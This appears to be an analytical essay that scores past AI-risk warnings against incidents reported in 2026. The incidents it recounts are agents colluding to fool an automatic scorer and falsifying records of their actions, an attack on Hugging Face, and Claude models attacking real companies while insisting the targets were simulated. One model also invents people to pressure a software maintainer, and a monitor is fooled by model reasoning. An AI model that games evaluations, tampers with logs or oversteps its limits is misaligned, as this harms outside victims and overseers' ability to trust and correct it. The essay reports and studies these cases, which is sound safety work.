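In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents hacking exercises in which each had to retrieve a piece of secret data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

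The agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some risked failing their own exercise to help the others. The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the investigation covered only one week, and OpenAI has said agents were already exchanging unauthorized messages during training in May.

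Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents of its own. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, copied the company's user data and deleted records. Another model, Mythos 5, published harmful software that outsiders installed, and then got into a security company's database.

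Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regrets making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Anyone who scored the incidents in July would have recorded the wrong cause.

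The third case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and stresses that no agent escaped, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. Of the three organizations, only OpenAI had agents that got around barriers meant to contain them, so only its case clearly matches the warnings about escape.

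AISI later tested whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood the situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted its code. They added to its working notes facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every replay, even after 16 additions. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

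That is hard to explain as simple ignorance. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task, though they admit their evidence about the cause is indirect. In Anthropic's replays of its own incident, Mythos 5 did stop once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

### How many trials lay behind them

The risk can look negligible or enormous depending on which runs are counted. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs in which a model had broken into an outside system, a rate of one in 69 million. But hardly any of the other runs combined a hacking exercise with an open internet connection. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had both, and these included six of the seven runs, a rate of one in 23,500. When Anthropic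 then built an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

In AISI's tests, agents did something unauthorized in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models did nothing unauthorized in 44 runs combined, but by the 3/n rule that is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

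Even these counts overstate the evidence, because the runs were not all independent. One of AISI's agents left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been reading one another's messages, so for estimating how often such an attack begins, they are closer to one trial than to 700. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that most of the agents OpenAI was testing never found the place where the others were exchanging messages.

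Experiments give a clearer count of how many chances a model had to fail. AISI tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic ran a similar test on some of the same models, but counted any severely harmful action.

| Model | AISI's scenarios | Anthropic's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
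| Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved better than Mythos 5 in both tests. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test, which matters because 30% and 1% would justify very different precautions. The newer models were also more likely to suspect that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of AISI's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better behavior and how much from recognizing tests better. Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code 32% of the time, but in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

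All these rates come from hacking exercises with safeguards off, and some of the exercises were impossible or seemed so to the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the July attack mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release. None of this shows how often a released model would misbehave on a task such as bookkeeping. But the incidents weren't artificial, because such testing is routine and the victims were real.

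### A list from 2016

One suitable list of old warnings is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Six researchers wrote it, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, a later co-founder of Anthropic. The paper describes five kinds of accident, using a cleaning robot as the example. The robot might knock over a vase because that was quicker than going around it. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might shut off its own vision.

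| Accident described in 2016 | What happened in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doing damage on the way to a goal | Claude models attacked outside companies while trying to finish an exercise | Hit |
| Cheating on the measure of success | OpenAI's agents worked together to fool the scorer | Hit |
| Doing more than people can afford to check | Investigators at OpenAI had to rely on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the transcripts | Partial hit |
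| Experimenting in dangerous ways | No clear case in these incidents | Not shown |
| Misjudging an unfamiliar situation | Claude models treated the real internet as a simulation | Partial hit, because biased reasoning was part of the cause |

That is a good result for people working ten years earlier with a hypothetical robot. But they were proposing research problems and gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody could have called them wrong if nothing had happened by 2026. The table shows that they chose sensible things to study, but not whether they were calibrated.

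Christiano's 2021 story of an AI that tampers with the cameras used to judge its work was also a good prediction, since OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their work for a similar reason. He gave no date for it either.

Warnings that AI would seek power for its own long-term use have less support. In a June progress report, METR (2026) wrote that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. Mowshowitz sees the predicted drive for power in the Hugging Face attack a month later, because the agents also collected knowledge and access for general use. But they collected these mostly to pass a test, so the attack matches the warnings only partly at best.

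Mowshowitz calls the affair "exactly what has been predicted", to a greater degree than he had thought possible. He also links to a list of surprises compiled by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators. If someone who studies these risks for a living was surprised, the old warnings must have predicted the kind of failure better than its size or form.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Two well-known warnings about people misusing AI proved less accurate. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed.

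Withholding the full GPT-2 model probably isn't why the predicted misuse failed to appear, although one could make that argument about precautions against the millennium bug. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University built a copy of the full model and put it online, so anyone who wanted to misuse such a program had one three months before OpenAI released its own. The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but partly right about the technology, since OpenAI reported in 2024 that covert propaganda campaigns were using its newer models, though without reaching many people. The company had also said in 2019 that it wasn't sure it was making the right decision, and a nine-month delay was a modest sacrifice to guard against a danger nobody could estimate.

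The warnings about 2024 were more prominent. That January, experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and the Forum cited AI and the many upcoming elections. The narrow prediction that someone would try to deceive voters with AI came true within days, when New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

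The predicted surge in AI misinformation didn't happen. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 known uses of AI in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Romania fits this conclusion least well, because its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that December, citing undisclosed use of AI among its reasons. But the allegations centered on undeclared money and coordinated TikTok accounts, neither of which requires AI.

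Precautions may have helped a little. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused about 250,000 requests for pictures of American candidates in the month before the vote, although people could get such pictures from other programs. Nobody can rule out that AI had a small effect on a close race. But the prediction that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections was mostly wrong, and anyone scoring such predictions should record it alongside those that came true in 2026.

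Both warnings concerned something people could already do. Propagandists already had plenty of false stories, so a machine that wrote more of them removed only a minor obstacle. Florêncio and Herley similarly argue that most computer attacks never happen because people don't find them worthwhile. The agents of 2026, however, did not need a person to decide that an attack was worthwhile.

### What the incidents change

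One real case refutes the claim that AI agents would never attack outsiders without being told to. It is also a good reason to expect more cases, at least in similar tests. But it is less obvious how much it should change an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Let W be the view that AI built with present methods would eventually take over, and take a reader who gave it a 5% chance before the incidents. By Bayes' rule,

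new odds of W = old odds × P(incidents | W) / P(incidents | not W).

Suppose she thinks incidents like these had a 90% chance of happening by now if W is true. If she thinks they had a 60% chance even if W is false, her estimate rises only to 7.3%. If she puts that second chance at just 10%, her estimate rises to 32%. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence for someone who thinks manageable AI would rarely behave this way than for someone who expected clumsy accidents of this sort from any new technology.

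The new evidence bears mainly on two of Carlsmith's six steps, the third, that safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones, and the fourth, that some unsafe ones do great damage. Raising the third from 40% to 60% and the fourth from 65% to 80% would lift his original total from 5.1% to 9.5%. Even someone who set the first four steps at 100% would get only 38%, because the total also depends on the fifth step, that such systems could permanently defeat everyone else.

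The record on that fifth step is mixed. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but by then it had been going on for up to three days. A person reading code carefully stopped the worst attempt. Anthropic found that one set of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. None of these agents was trying to take over anything, so their failures are weak evidence of how well people would do against one that was.

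### Why METR called the risk low

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training.

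The reason matters because the risk, as with a human attacker, depends on both whether a model tries and whether it would succeed. If there is a 20% chance that a model tries and a 0.1% chance that it would succeed, the risk is 0.02%. If a more capable successor is just as likely to try but has a 10% chance of succeeding, the risk is 2%, a hundred times higher. An estimate that is low because a model's abilities are weak therefore has to be redone for each new model.

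Jurkovic and colleagues also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If a report would probably look the same whether the danger was low or high, reading it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much wider access for a second review, on the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among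 its limitations that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

### Schneier's own forecasts

The same procedure can be applied to Schneier's forecasts about AI. In a 2018 book he wrote that he was less worried about AI than about the simpler technologies it grew out of, and that any new security risks would be visible "long before they get here". He repeated the passage in June 2023, after signing a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), he explained that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He thought the danger was comparable to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". When he signed, he had focused on the comparison and overlooked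 the word "extinction".

The 2018 forecast was partly right. Some people did foresee this kind of failure. Schneier, for example, began writing in 2021 about AI systems that would hack other systems on their own. But the organizations running the tests did not foresee these particular failures. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and AISI says the agents went further than it had anticipated.

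In 2025 Schneier endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *All Praise for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page on the book's website, he called it a sober book on "the very real risks of AI" and said that skeptics and believers both needed to understand its arguments, but he didn't say the arguments were right. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, praised the book on the same page while saying he was skeptical that AI was heading towards human extinction, so an endorsement there doesn't reliably indicate agreement.

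Schneier's 2026 essays are about agents that do what people ask in ways nobody wanted. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) give three examples: an agent that deleted a company's database, another that canceled strangers' gym reservations to get its user into a full class, and the attack on Hugging Face. They say OpenAI's model broke in to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues had reported a week earlier that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer. In a November essay adapted from an August talk, Schneier recalled that he had once described AI hacking as mostly science fiction, "but not stupid science fiction", and wrote that it was now starting to happen.

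He could consistently believe that AI agents will do a great deal of damage through loopholes and misunderstood instructions but won't wipe out humanity. In his comment on the book, he gives no probability and does not withdraw what he wrote in 2023, so neither side can fairly claim that he has switched to its view.
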